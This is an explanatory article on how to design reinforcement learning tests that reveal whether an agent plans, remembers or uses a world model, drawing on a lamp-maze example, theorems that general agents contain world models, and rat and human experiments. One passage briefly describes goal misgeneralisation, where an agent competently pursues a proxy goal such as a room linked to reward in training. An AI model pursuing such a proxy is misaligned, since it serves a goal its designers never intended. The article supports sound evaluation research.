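# Designing training and test tasks that show whether reinforcement learning agents plan, remember and use a model of the world

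## What is being tested, and why training scores cannot show it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program, called an agent, learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The agent observes its surroundings, chooses an action, receives a new observation and sometimes a reward, and adjusts itself to collect more reward over time. Researchers have used the method to train programs that play board games and video games, control robots and reason in language.

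A high training score shows that an agent has found a way to get the reward, but not which way. The agent may repeat a fixed routine, rely on values learned from past rewards, or use a model of its world to predict the consequences of its options. It can earn the same training score with any of these strategies, yet they can produce different results when something in the environment changes. Researchers therefore design separate test tasks in which the strategies lead to different actions.

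### Agents, rewards and policies

An agent acts on an environment, and the condition of the environment at a given moment is its state. In a maze, the state might be the agent's square and the position of every door. The agent's policy is the rule that maps what it has observed to its next action. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) defines a policy over the whole history of observations and actions, because a single observation is often not enough to determine the state. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives the example of an image of a door, which could come from many places, each needing a different action. An agent that sees this image needs some memory of how it got there.

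Training usually runs in episodes, each with a beginning and an end. The agent's objective is the largest expected return, which is the sum of its rewards with later ones counted for less. The discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 written γ, sets how much less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

In Murphy's example γ is 0.99. At the start, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps is worth 0.99¹⁵ = 0.86, and one that arrives after 17 steps is worth 0.84, so the agent does slightly better by hurrying. With γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts. Setting γ = 1 − 1/T gives an agent a horizon of roughly T steps, which is 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. This matters for testing because at γ = 0.9 a reward of 1 that is 50 steps away is worth about 0.005, and an agent that ignores it may be following its training objective exactly.

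### One maze, several ways to solve it

Suppose a maze has four rooms in a ring (south, west, north and east), with a door between each room and its neighbours. The agent starts every training episode in the south room and earns a reward of 1 for picking up a lamp, which is always in the north room. The route to the lamp takes 4 steps through the west room and 6 through the east room. The discount factor is 0.9.

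One agent has memorised a route. It holds a list of four moves and carries them out in order, whatever it observes.

Another agent uses stored values. For each square and each move it keeps a number, its estimate of the return after making that move there. At the start the number for going west is 0.9⁴ = 0.66 and the number for going east is 0.9⁶ = 0.53, so it goes west. It can learn these numbers by Q-learning, a standard method that applies one update after every move:

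Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + η[r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

Here s is the square, a the move, r the reward received, s′ the square the agent reaches, and η a small step size. The update moves the stored number part of the way towards the reward plus the discounted highest number stored for the next square. Over many episodes, the lamp's value spreads back from the north room to the start. The table does not record which room lies behind which door.

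The last agent is a planner. It has a map of the rooms and doors with the lamp marked on it. Before moving, it traces both routes on the map and picks the shorter one.

All of these agents fetch the lamp in four steps every time, so they all score 100% in training. We can tell them apart by changing the maze, but not by running more episodes of the same kind, because they all act identically in those.

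Suppose the agent now starts in the east room. An agent following a memorised list of moves hits a wall. The planner reaches the lamp, and so does the agent with stored values, provided it passed through the east room during training and has values for the squares there. Passing this test therefore rules out a memorised route but does not yet show whether the agent uses a model.

Next, the experimenter puts the start back and moves the lamp to the east room. How the agent learns of the move determines what the test measures. Suppose the experimenter places the agent beside the lamp a few times so that it picks the lamp up, then places it in the now empty north room, and finally returns it to the south room. These visits correct the stored values nearby, but the two values at the start remain 0.66 and 0.53 because each update changes only the stored value for the square and move just tried.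 The agent with stored values therefore sets off west towards an empty room, while the planner goes east at once. This revaluation test changes the value of an outcome, or the route to it, and checks whether the agent changes the choices leading to that outcome without being retrained on them.

Passing it does not prove that the agent planned. An agent can also store a successor map, a prediction of which squares it will go on to visit under its present policy. It keeps the reward at each square separately and combines the two:

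V(s) = Σ M(s,s′) w(s′)

M(s,s′) is the expected number of future visits to s′ starting from s, discounted for delay, and w(s′) is the reward there. When the lamp moves, only w has to change, and the values at the start are then correct immediately. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* describes a simulation of this in which an agent first explored a grid at random, then learned about a reward by being placed on the rewarded square repeatedly, without travelling there. On its first trial afterwards, its values gave the shortest path from a distant start. The random exploration helped, because an agent that had only walked west would poorly predict what follows from going east.

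The successor map fails when a door is shut. The experimenter puts the lamp back in the north room, shuts the door between the west and north rooms, and lets the agent discover the closed door from inside the west room before returning it to the start. The planner removes the door from its map and takes the six-step route east. Stored values and the successor map still favour going west, because both were learned from earlier journeys through that door.

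| Strategy | Start moved to east room | Lamp moved to east room | West–north door shut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised route | Fails | Goes to the north room | Stops at the shut door |
| Stored values | Succeeds on familiar squares | Sets off west | Sets off west |
| Successor map | Succeeds on familiar squares | Sets off east | Sets off west |
| Planner | Succeeds | Sets off east | Sets off east |

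The entries are for the first attempt, before any relearning. With enough further experience, the agents with stored values or a successor map would also correct themselves, so a test that averages over many attempts can obscure the difference.

The successor map is a serious rival to planning as an explanation of how animals navigate. In *Predictive maps in rats and humans for spatial navigation*, humans, rats and simulated agents had to reach a hidden goal by finding detours and shortcuts as obstructions frequently changed. The paths of both species most resembled those of agents with a successor map, though the humans also showed some features of a planner.

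### Three claims about models

A world model is information an agent can use to predict the consequences of its actions. Model-based behaviour changes as if the agent had recomputed those consequences from a world model, including in places it has not recently visited. Model-free behaviour comes from stored action values or habits, which change only as the agent experiences the rewards again.

Engineers use the same labels for designs. *World Models* (2026), a survey, distinguishes agents that learn an explicit model of how their environment changes from agents that learn their behaviour directly from rewards. The phrase "world model" is used even more loosely. Zhu finds it applied to video generators, learned simulators and even plain policies, on the grounds that a good policy must capture something of its world. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) separates explicit models,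 which a program can run forward like a simulator, from implicit ones, where the knowledge is held in the network's internal representations. Because usage varies so much, it helps to separate three claims that people often conflate: that an agent behaves as if it had a model, that it contains the information of a model, and that it plans with that model.

To say that an agent behaves as if it had a model is a claim only about its actions, and tests like the shut door give direct evidence about it. In *The LoCA Regret*, Van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020) identify model-based behaviour by how quickly a new observation changes the policy throughout the environment. An ideal model-based agent reconsiders its whole policy after each observation. They also concede that very different internal processes may produce similar behaviour, and that a yes-or-no label stops being useful for agents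 between the purely model-based and the purely model-free. The successor map is a good example of such an agent, because it behaves like a planner when the lamp moves but like a habit-driven agent when the door shuts.

The claim that an agent contains a world model is a claim about what is inside its network. Researchers usually check it with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read specific information from the network's internal activity. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, add conditions to rule out trivial findings. The information must be harder to read from the network's input than from its internal activity, and the task must not demand it as output. If the maze agent's camera looks down on the whole maze, finding the floor plan inside its network is weak evidence of a world model. Perfect prediction is not enough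 by their standard either, because a program could predict every tic-tac-toe board from a lookup table of move sequences, and they see no use in calling that a model of the game. Their definition requires less than the one used here, because it covers only the present state of the world and leaves the effects of actions to later work. A network could satisfy it by representing where the agent stands, with no information about where a step north would lead.

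A network can also contain information that it does not use. Li and colleagues note that one part of the internal activity could hold the world model while the output depends only on another part. A probe would then find the model even though it has no effect on the output. Researchers can test for an effect by changing the internal activity and observing what the network does. Li and colleagues cite a network trained to continue Amazon reviews, in which one neuron tracked the sentiment of the text. The network wrote negative text when researchers fixed that neuron at zero and positive text when they fixed it at one, which showed that the neuron had a causal role.

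Planning with a model requires still more. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, require that an agent form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be influenced by them when it acts. They studied an agent with no explicit world model that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Agents of this design had already behaved like planners, for example by playing better when given extra computing time. Because other mechanisms might have produced this behaviour, Bush and colleagues looked for plans inside the network, and found them. The term "model-free" was therefore misleading about what the agent had learned, though it correctly described how the engineers had built it.

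None of these claims guarantees the others. A large enough lookup table can match a planner on every test anyone runs, and a planner can fail them all if its map is wrong, a risk that *World Models* calls model bias. An agent may also pass the shut-door test using only stored values when it chooses, if it used its model between episodes to rehearse imagined journeys and update those values.

### Three ways behaviour can depend on time

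Temporal behaviour here means behaviour that depends on remembering earlier events, timing intervals, or looking ahead, which is choosing an action because of its consequences several steps later. The lamp maze can be adapted to test each. In the memory version, a coloured light at the start shows which room holds the lamp and then goes out. In the timing version, a door opens briefly ten steps after a bell, with no clock in view. In the look-ahead version, the north room is locked and the key is in the east room, where picking it up earns no reward by itself.

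An agent may have one of these abilities and lack the others, and it may pass a test for each by simpler means. The light test does not measure internal memory if the agent can turn to face the correct door while the light is on and then walk forward. An agent that sees its last few observations together, as is common in video games, needs no other memory if the light was on in one of them. In the key task, an agent can rely on stored values instead of looking ahead, because after enough episodes picking up the key acquires a high value itself. Pursuing a distant reward is therefore weak evidence that an agent looks ahead. A test of look-ahead has to change the consequences of actions in a way that the stored values do not yet reflect.

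### What training tasks do and what test tasks do

Whether a test is fair depends on what the agent met in training, so it helps to describe training and test tasks with the same mathematics. A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a reward function, a distribution of starting states, and a rule giving the probability of each next state from the current state and action. A contextual Markov decision process adds a context that stays fixed within an episode but may differ between episodes. The context can change the rewards, the next-state probabilities, the starting state or what the agent observes, and it may be hidden from the agent. The result is a family of related environments with a probability distribution over them.

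*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with Procgen, a set of video games in which a program generates each level from a number called a seed. The seed is the context. The usual procedure trains an agent on 200 fixed levels of a game and tests it on the full range. The generalisation gap is the difference between the agent's average return on the training contexts and on the test contexts. A small gap can mislead, because an agent that acts at random does equally badly on both and has a gap of about zero.

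Much reinforcement learning research has tested agents only in the environment where they trained. Kirk and colleagues point out that this was the practice on popular benchmarks such as Atari games, and that the resulting policies often failed on slightly altered versions of the environment.

In the lamp maze, the context is the starting room, the lamp's room and the set of open doors. When an agent trains on a single context, a memorised route, stored values and planning all earn the same reward, so the reward does not favour any of them. Varying the starting room makes the memorised route fail during training. If the lamp is always in the north room, the agent may learn to go to that room and ignore the lamp. The north room is then a proxy, a feature that goes with reward in training but not in general. An agent that competently pursues such a wrong goal in new conditions shows goal misgeneralisation.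 Varying the lamp's position, with the lamp in view, breaks the link between the lamp and the north room.

Variation does not force an agent to plan, at least on this scale. Four starting rooms with three other rooms for the lamp make 12 combinations, which an agent could memorise. Four doors, each open or shut, raise the number to as many as 192, some of them unsolvable. As the family of tasks grows, learning a separate habit for every case becomes less practical and a reusable model more useful. The theorems in the next section formalise this link.

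Test tasks are meant to reveal which strategy the agent learned in training. A random draw of new levels often does this poorly, because several strategies may do well on most of them. Kirk and colleagues argue that purely random generation of environments limits the precision of research, and recommend combining it with factors that the experimenter can control. The shut door is such a factor. It is a weaker test, though, if visibly shut doors were common in training, since the agent may then have learned a separate response to each pattern. Broad training therefore makes a clean test harder to design, and the experimenter has to reserve some kind of change for testing.

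The experimenter also has to decide what may still change in the agent during the test. Kirk and colleagues study the strict case, in which the agent gets no further training on the test environments. Even then, an agent whose policy depends on its history can adapt within an episode through its internal memory, while its network weights stay fixed.

### Why fast learning is weak evidence of a model

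How quickly an agent learns a single task is also weak evidence that it uses a model. A model can speed up learning by letting the agent learn more from each piece of experience, but van Seijen and colleagues argue that learning speed on one task also reflects how well the agent explores, generalises and represents what it observes. A model also saves the most experience when the agent reuses it on another task, which a single-task test doesn't measure.

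They show the confusion in a small grid world with two exits, using regret, which measures how far an agent's performance falls short of the best possible. Here it counts training steps, weighted by how often the agent still fails to reach the better exit in time. A learner that built a model and recomputed its values from it had a regret of 7.29 thousand steps. When the researchers added an irrelevant random variable that multiplied the number of states by five, its regret rose to 32.98 thousand. Sarsa(λ), a model-free learner, had a regret of 30.09 thousand without the extra variable, so it appeared to learn slightly faster than the model-based learner did with it.

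The researchers then trained both learners on an earlier version of the task and let them experience a changed reward only in the area around one exit. When returned to the full grid, Sarsa(λ) still had a regret of 14,920 steps, while the handicapped model-based learner had a regret of zero.

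## What theorems say a generalising agent must have learned

A wide range of tasks makes it impractical for an agent to learn a separate habit for each one. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent cannot succeed at some sets of tasks without information about how the world works. If an agent is competent at goals with several parts, its choices must encode the probabilities that govern its environment. The proof also gives a method for recovering those probabilities from the agent's choices, which is directly relevant to designing a test.

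### The assumptions

The theorem applies to a fully observable environment with finitely many states and at least two actions. The transition probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other, so it can recover from any mistake.

The agent receives a goal instead of a reward. The simplest goal is to reach one of a set of target states now, at the next step, or eventually. A sequential goal combines several of these in a fixed order, and its depth, n, is the number of sub-goals. A goal can also offer alternatives. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine through a series of exact steps or find an engineer and report the fault. To choose well, the robot has to compare how likely each option is to succeed.

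Depth counts sub-goals and not steps. "Eventually reach the north room" has depth 1 however long the route is.

Competence means a failure rate of at most δ, measured against the best possible policy:

P(agent achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best policy achieves the goal)

If the best policy achieves a goal 60% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must achieve it at least 54% of the time. The agent must do this for every goal up to depth n, although the proof uses only a small subset of them. Richens and colleagues also assume that the agent always makes the same choice in the same circumstances, but they assume nothing about its design or training.

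### The bound

Write P for the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's policy determines an estimate of P whose error is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error at n = 5 is at most √(0.5/3.6), or about 0.37. That bound is nearly worthless, since always guessing 0.5 is off by at most 0.5. At n = 50 the bound falls to √(0.5/44.1), or about 0.11.

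Greater depth can make up for a high failure rate. An agent with δ = 0.9, which achieves a tenth of the best possible success rate, is subject to the same bound of 0.11 if it maintains that performance up to depth 442. But an agent can remain ignorant of rare events. For P = 0.01, with n = 50 and δ = 0.1, the bound is 0.021, twice the probability itself, so an agent that treats the event as impossible can still be within the bound.

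If nothing in the environment is random, P is 0 or 1 and the bound is zero. So if each door in a maze is either always open or always shut, an agent that meets the standard there must encode exactly which doors are open and which are shut.

### How choices reveal a probability

The extraction method offers the agent a bet. Suppose one door in the lamp maze sticks, and a push opens it with probability P. The experimenter gives the agent a goal with two alternatives:

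- step left first, then push the door on ten separate occasions and have it open at most k times;
- step right first, then push the door on ten separate occasions and have it open more than k times.

The agent cannot affect how often the door opens. It can always return to the door and try again, so its chance of success depends only on which alternative it picks. The experimenter needs to see only the agent's first step to know which one it picked.

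The experimenter then repeats the question with k raised from 0 to 10. If P is 0.7, the chances around the middle are these:

| k | Opens at most k times | Opens more than k times | Better first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Right |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Right |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Left |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Left |

A perfect agent switches from right to left at k = 7. The method subtracts a half and divides by the number of tries, which gives an estimate of 0.65. An agent with δ = 0.1 has to switch at the same place, because the worse alternative always falls more than 10% short of the better one. An agent with δ = 0.5 may switch at 6, 7 or 8, which gives an estimate of 0.55, 0.65 or 0.75. More tries narrow the range. Each try uses two sub-goals, getting to the door and seeing the result of the push. The first step uses one more, so ten tries make a goal of depth 21.

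Repeating this for every state, action and next state recovers the whole table of probabilities. The method needs no access to the agent's network, and it works unchanged on any agent and environment that meet the assumptions. However, the agent must accept such goals, which rules out most agents trained on a single reward.

### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the method, which asks the agent to choose between a run of successes and a run of failures of different lengths. They used a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes. Their agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random exploration, with ten agents for each amount of training.

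With goals built from up to 50 tries, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.157 for agents with 500 steps of experience and 0.034 for agents with 10,000. Longer goals could not recover what an agent had never learned, so the error for the agents with 500 steps fell only from 0.171 at the shortest setting to 0.155 at the longest.

The researchers also compared the error with n, the greatest depth at which an agent kept its average failure rate to 0.04. The error fell roughly as n to the power −1/2, so agents that could handle goals four times as deep had about half the error. The theorem does not explain this result, because every agent failed some goals completely. Each agent's worst-case δ was therefore 1, and the bound guarantees nothing at that value. The method can evidently still work when an agent fails some goals completely, if the agent does well on average.

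The agents in this experiment were designed to be model-based. Each estimated the transition probabilities from its exploration and planned with them, so the experiment tests whether the method can recover a model that is known to be there, not whether agents trained by reward alone acquire one. The probabilities of the 20 possible next states add up to 1, so if the error is averaged over all of them, as the paper's appendix states, guessing zero for every probability would give an average error of 0.05. With goals of up to 50 tries, the error was lower than this only for agents with 5,000 or more steps of experience.

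### Why immediate goals reveal nothing

At n = 1 the bound is infinite. Richens and colleagues prove a second theorem, which shows that this is not just a weakness of the first proof. If an agent pursues only targets that must be reached at the very next step, its policy puts no limit on any transition probability, even if the agent is optimal.

To be optimal for immediate goals, an agent needs to know only which action is most likely to land it in the target states. The proof uses a simple case, like a door that opens equally often whether the agent pushes, pulls or kicks it. Pushing is then optimal whether the door opens 1% of the time or 99%, so an observer who sees the agent push can't tell how often the door opens.

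Training an agent on single-step goals therefore cannot ensure that it encodes a model of the world, and testing it on them cannot show whether it has one. This applies to training with a discount factor of 0 and to any test that scores each move only by its immediate result.

Making the route longer is not enough to fix this, because fetching the lamp takes several steps but has a depth of 1, and with no time limit even an agent that wanders at random eventually gets there. The goals in the first theorem are demanding because they combine several sub-goals with a choice between alternatives with different odds. A designer can add such a choice to a small environment, for example by offering a short route through a door that sticks and a long route through one that doesn't, and then varying how many times the agent has to pass.

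The good regulator theorem, which Conant and Ashby published in 1970, has the same weakness. According to Richens and colleagues, it shows only that, under several strong assumptions, a regulator that keeps its environment as orderly as possible must respond to each state in a fixed way. People often cite it as proof of a stronger claim, that anything able to control a system must contain a model of it. Conant and Ashby call the fixed response a model, but it may be the same in every state, so a heater that is always on would count as a model of the weather. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) connects this problem to depth, because a constant policy can be good enough for immediate control but fails once the task requires coordination over many steps.

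### Adapting to a changed world takes more

So far, only the goals have varied. Moving the lamp and telling the agent its new location would also change only the goal. Shutting a door changes the world itself, and an earlier theorem in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) covers such changes. The paper describes the environment as a causal network, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and a probability for each effect given its causes. The agent observes some of the variables and makes one decision. An experimenter may alter any variable, such as by fixing its value, or choose at random between several alterations. The agent knows which alteration applies but gets no practice under it.

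If the agent decides optimally under all such alterations, its decisions are enough, in almost every environment, to reconstruct the causal network of all variables that influence the outcome, including those the agent never observes. If the agent is slightly suboptimal, the error in the reconstruction grows in proportion to the agent's regret, and the reconstruction may miss weak causal links. The proof, which resembles the bet on the sticking door, mixes two alterations in varying proportions to find the proportion at which the agent changes its decision.

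Richens and Everitt illustrate this with a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a certain treatment. The doctor cannot experiment on them. To keep making good decisions, the doctor must know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases produce the symptoms.

Adapting to a changed world takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a fixed one. Suppose a warning light and a lock in the maze always change together. An agent that knows how often each of its actions leads to "light on, door locked" can plan for any goal, whether the lock controls the light or the light's circuit controls the lock. Then the experimenter keeps the light permanently on. The door will stay locked if the light's circuit controls the lock, but if the lock controls the light, the light no longer shows whether the door is locked. An agent told only that the light will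 stay on cannot choose well without knowing which controls the other, and this cannot be determined from the transition probabilities.

This means that success on many new goals does not show that an agent can handle a changed environment, so the two need separate tests.

The 2024 theorem assumes that the agent's decision does not affect the environment, which is a serious restriction for reinforcement learning. The theorem applies to a doctor sorting patients by risk, but not to a robot that moves things around. Richens and Everitt expected that this restriction could be removed, and Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) have since proved a version without it in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*. The full result also requires an agent that copes with interventions on every variable in the environment, and this requirement is harder to relax in practice.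 Richens and Everitt expect agents with narrower abilities to reveal only part of the network.

### Chance, hidden states and memory

Many trained agents choose their actions partly at random, and many cannot see the whole state of their environment. The 2025 theorem covers neither case, but *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to both.

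Randomness weakens the guarantee. An agent that flips a coin between the two alternatives, then carries out its choice perfectly, achieves at least half the best possible success rate on every bet without knowing anything about the door. The extended theorem therefore requires δ below 0.5, and its bound is looser. For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and 25 tries, the error can be up to about 0.19, compared with 0.11 for an agent that doesn't randomise. Cifuentes also shows that for agents that don't randomise, much simpler goals are enough, each with only two alternatives, such as a run of successes or a run of failures. The error then shrinks roughly in proportion to (log n)/n.

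Cifuentes points out that the extension to hidden states is weaker than it sounds, because the theorem would hold even for an agent that sees nothing. After its first step, such an agent can wander at random until it happens to reach the door and push, since it has no time limit. It can satisfy the goal without finding out that it has, and it only needs to know which alternative is more likely. The result also depends on stating goals in terms of the true state of the world. If the goals concern only what the agent observes, and every state looks the same, then the best policy does not depend on the transition probabilities, so nobody can recover them from it. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for taking too long might make the theorem false.

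Nayebi takes a different approach to hidden states, which is more useful for testing memory. The agent bets on what it will observe after a given series of actions. In the version of the lamp maze where a coloured light shows where the lamp is and then goes out, a history with a red light and one with a blue light end in the same view. The agent bets on whether it will find the lamp if it goes west, which is true after red and false after blue. If its memory is the same in both cases, it must place the same bet, and it will be right only half the time. Even if the colour is a less reliable clue, with the lamp in the west 75% of the time after red and 25% after blue, an agent whose memory is the same after both colours falls short of the best possible score by at least a third on average.

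An agent with lower regret than that must distinguish the two histories in memory. Both histories end in the same view, so the agent cannot pass by turning to face the correct door while the light is on. The argument shows only that the agent remembers the distinctions that the bets depend on, so it can forget the colour of the light if no bet depends on it.

Nayebi also shows why a test should vary the odds. An agent that believes an event has a 60% chance will place the same even-money bet as one that believes it has a 90% chance, so even perfect bets show only which outcome the agent considers more likely. The designer can instead offer a choice between betting on the event and entering a lottery with known odds, and repeat the offer with different lotteries. The odds at which the agent switches give its estimate of the event's probability, just as the value of k did for the sticking door.

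### Is the competence assumption realistic?

The 2025 theorem requires an agent's failure rate to stay within the same bound on every goal the proof uses. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that real agents are good at some things and bad at others, so a few irrelevant failures can make a worst-case guarantee meaningless. Agents can also fail at latent goals, which they saw often in training but were never told to reach.

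Lu and colleagues prove that if a suboptimal agent chooses its actions from the current state and goal alone, then for any failure rate below 1 there is a goal deep enough that the agent fails more often than that. This can happen because small losses compound. An agent that falls 1% short of the best possible on each sub-goal is about 40% short after 50 sub-goals and 99% short after 460.

The theorem still holds for any agent that meets the standard at a given depth, but this objection undercuts one inference from it. Richens and colleagues note that for any failure rate below 1, a large enough depth makes the recovered model as accurate as one likes. For the agents that Lu and colleagues describe, the failure rate will not stay constant as the depth increases.

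Nayebi's version replaces the worst-case standard with the average regret over all the bets. This better matches the 2025 experiment, where the method worked on agents that failed some goals completely. However deep the goals are, though, the bound on the average error stays above the average regret, so the guarantee for an agent with an average regret of 0.1 cannot be better than 0.1.

Lu and colleagues instead certify one transition at a time, such as opening a particular door, by querying the agent about it and checking whether its choices are consistent with the true probability. For transitions that pass, they derive a tighter bound when the failure rate is small. In their experiment with 20 states, the bound was 0.67% at a depth of 100, compared with 5.31% from the earlier formula. In a maze with 625 cells, the agent fetched a key and opened a door by a nearly optimal route when these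 were placed at certified transitions, but it often got stuck in loops when a pen and paper were placed at uncertified ones.

The check requires the true probability, or a good estimate of it. The method discards transitions on which the agent's choices disagree with the truth, so the errors among certified transitions are small partly because of this selection. Needing the true probabilities would be a severe limitation for an agent operating in the real world, but it matters much less for someone who has built the test environment and can look them up.

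Lu and colleagues also warn about reading models into behaviour. When an agent performs badly on a set of goals, an observer can always construct a false model of the world in which the same behaviour would be competent. For example, an agent that keeps walking to a shut door looks sensible if we suppose it believes the door is open, but it may have no beliefs about doors and be repeating a habit. Richens and colleagues can recover something like the agent's own model, right or wrong, but only by assuming that it has one and acts nearly optimally according to it.

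### Containing a model and using it

Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025) published *General agents need world models* in conference proceedings. A later version changed "need" in the title to "contain", which is closer to their result. They prove that the policy contains information about the environment, but they say this does not show that the agent uses that information for planning or anything else.

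An agent could meet the competence standard perfectly by looking up each action in an enormous table, compiled by someone else, that lists the best action for every goal and every history. The extraction method would recover an accurate model from this agent's answers, even though the agent never predicts anything. Li and colleagues' definition of a world model excludes lookup tables, so this agent would not have one by their standard. Saying that an agent "contains" a world model is therefore a weaker claim here than in studies that search for a model inside a network.

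The table would also fail the shut-door test. None of its entries change when the door closes, so the agent keeps walking west. This is consistent with the theorem, which assumes that the environment stays the same. So an agent can meet all the theorem's conditions without showing model-based behaviour.

Such a table is unrealistic for a large family of goals. Cifuentes calculates that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so a network of limited size would have to compress its answers, and a model of the environment is an efficient way to do that. This is a reason to expect broad training to produce agents that compute with a model, but it is not part of the proof. The extraction method needs far fewer goals. In the simplest version Cifuentes describes, the number of goals for each transition grows only in proportion to n, which is few enough to memorise in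 a small environment. If a designer trains an agent on the same bets that later serve as the test, correct answers may show only that the agent has memorised them.

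## Lessons from experiments on animals and people

Long before anyone trained neural networks by reward, psychologists tested whether rats were acting from habit or from knowledge of the world. They let an animal learn about a place before putting a reward there, or changed one fact about a familiar task and watched what the animal chose next. Many tests of planning in artificial agents borrow these designs and can have the same weaknesses.

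### Learning a maze without a reward

In 1929 Hugh Blodgett ran hungry rats through a maze once a day and counted their wrong turns. One group found food at the end from the first day and improved steadily. Two other groups found no food in the maze at first, one for two days and the other for six, and ate later in their home cages. Their errors fell little while the maze was empty, then dropped sharply the day after they first found food there. One meal could hardly have taught them a whole series of turns. They had apparently learned the layout on the unrewarded runs but had no reason to use it until they found food. Psychologists call this latent learning.

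In 1930, Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik extended the unrewarded period to ten days and added a group that never found food. Rats that first found food on day 11 did as well by the next day as rats that had found it from the start. The group without food kept wandering, so extra practice alone doesn't explain the improvement.

Critics objected that leaving the maze at the end of an unrewarded run may itself be rewarding to a rat. With an artificial agent, the experimenter can set the reward to exactly zero, as in latent-goal tests of neural networks.

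Latent learning is evidence against the view that animals learn only by strengthening rewarded moves, but it doesn't require planning. A rat could learn a successor representation while it explores and add the value of the food later. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* models latent learning in a similar way.

Detours are harder to explain without a model. In another experiment, Tolman and Honzik gave rats a short, a medium and a long path to food, with the short and medium paths joining before the end. The rats learned to take the short path, or the medium one if a block closed the start of the short one. The experimenters then put the block on the stretch that both paths shared. Most rats went straight to the long path, whereas a rat following its learned order of preference would have tried the medium path first and met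 the same block.

An animal may pass a shortcut test without using a mental map. In 1946 Tolman and two colleagues taught rats a roundabout route to food, then blocked it and offered 18 new alleys that fanned out from the start. The alley the rats chose most often pointed almost directly at where the food had been. However, a lamp had stood near the food, so the rats could have simply headed for the light. A visible marker at the goal can spoil a test of an artificial agent in the same way.

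Tolman brought these experiments together in a 1948 article, *Cognitive Maps in Rats and Men*. Psychologists and philosophers often read it as an early claim that animals have internal representations of the world. In *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, Delmore (2025) argues that this interpretation reads later psychology into the article and badly distorts it.

### Making an outcome worthless

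Outcome devaluation is the standard revaluation test for animals. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, describe a typical version:

1. A rat learns to press two levers, each of which delivers food pellets of a different flavour.
2. Away from the levers, the experimenter pairs one flavour with illness, so that the rat no longer wants it.
3. The rat returns to the levers, which now deliver nothing, and the experimenter counts the presses on each.

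If one flavour is spoiled, a rat that knows which lever leads to which flavour will avoid the lever for that flavour, but a rat that relies on stored values will press both as before, because neither lever has ever given it anything bad.

The levers deliver no food in the last step because a single bad pellet would start to correct the stored value. The second lever is a control, because a rat that feels ill or notices the food has stopped may press less overall, but this should reduce pressing on both levers equally.

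The amount of training can change the result. Under suitable conditions, rats avoid the lever for the spoiled flavour early in training but press both levers after much more practice. Researchers have interpreted this as a shift from model-based to model-free control. Testing an artificial agent only at the end of a long training run could miss a similar shift, so it is worth also testing copies saved during training.

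### Changed rewards and changed routes

A successor map can pass a devaluation test, so, as in the lamp maze, an experimenter has to change a route to separate it from planning. The map's exact definition shows why. For a state s and a possible later state s′, it stores

M(s,s′) = E[ Σ γᵗ 1(sₜ = s′) | s₀ = s ]

The sum is over steps t = 0, 1, 2, …, and 1(sₜ = s′) equals 1 if the agent is in s′ at step t and 0 otherwise. As before, multiplying each state's discounted visits by its reward and adding up the results gives the value of s.

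*Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* credits this way of splitting up a value to Peter Dayan. An agent can learn the map without planning, as *Learning predictive cognitive maps with spiking neurons during behavior and replays* points out, by using the same kind of update that teaches stored values. After a step from s to the next state s⁺, the update is

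M(s,s′) ← M(s,s′) + η[1(s = s′) + γM(s⁺,s′) − M(s,s′)]

The update changes only the entries for the state the agent has just left. If a route changes further on, the entries for the start stay out of date until the agent travels from the start again.

*Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes a task for people that uses this. Suppose a participant sees pictures of a sun, a tree and a boat, in that order, followed by $10, and pictures of a moon, a fish and a drum, in that order, followed by $1. With γ = 0.9, the sun is worth 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 and the moon is worth 0.81.

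The participant then sees only the second half of each sequence, with one of two changes:

- In the reward condition, the payments swap. Tree still leads to boat, which now pays $1, and fish still leads to drum, which now pays $10.
- In the route condition, the last pictures swap. Tree now leads to drum, which still pays $1, and fish leads to boat, which still pays $10.

Finally, the participant chooses between the sun and the moon, having seen neither since the change. The moon is now the better start by the same amount in both conditions. A planner switches to the moon in both, while an agent with stored values keeps choosing the sun. An agent with a successor map switches only in the reward condition, because after a change of route its map still predicts that the sun leads to the boat, which still pays $10.

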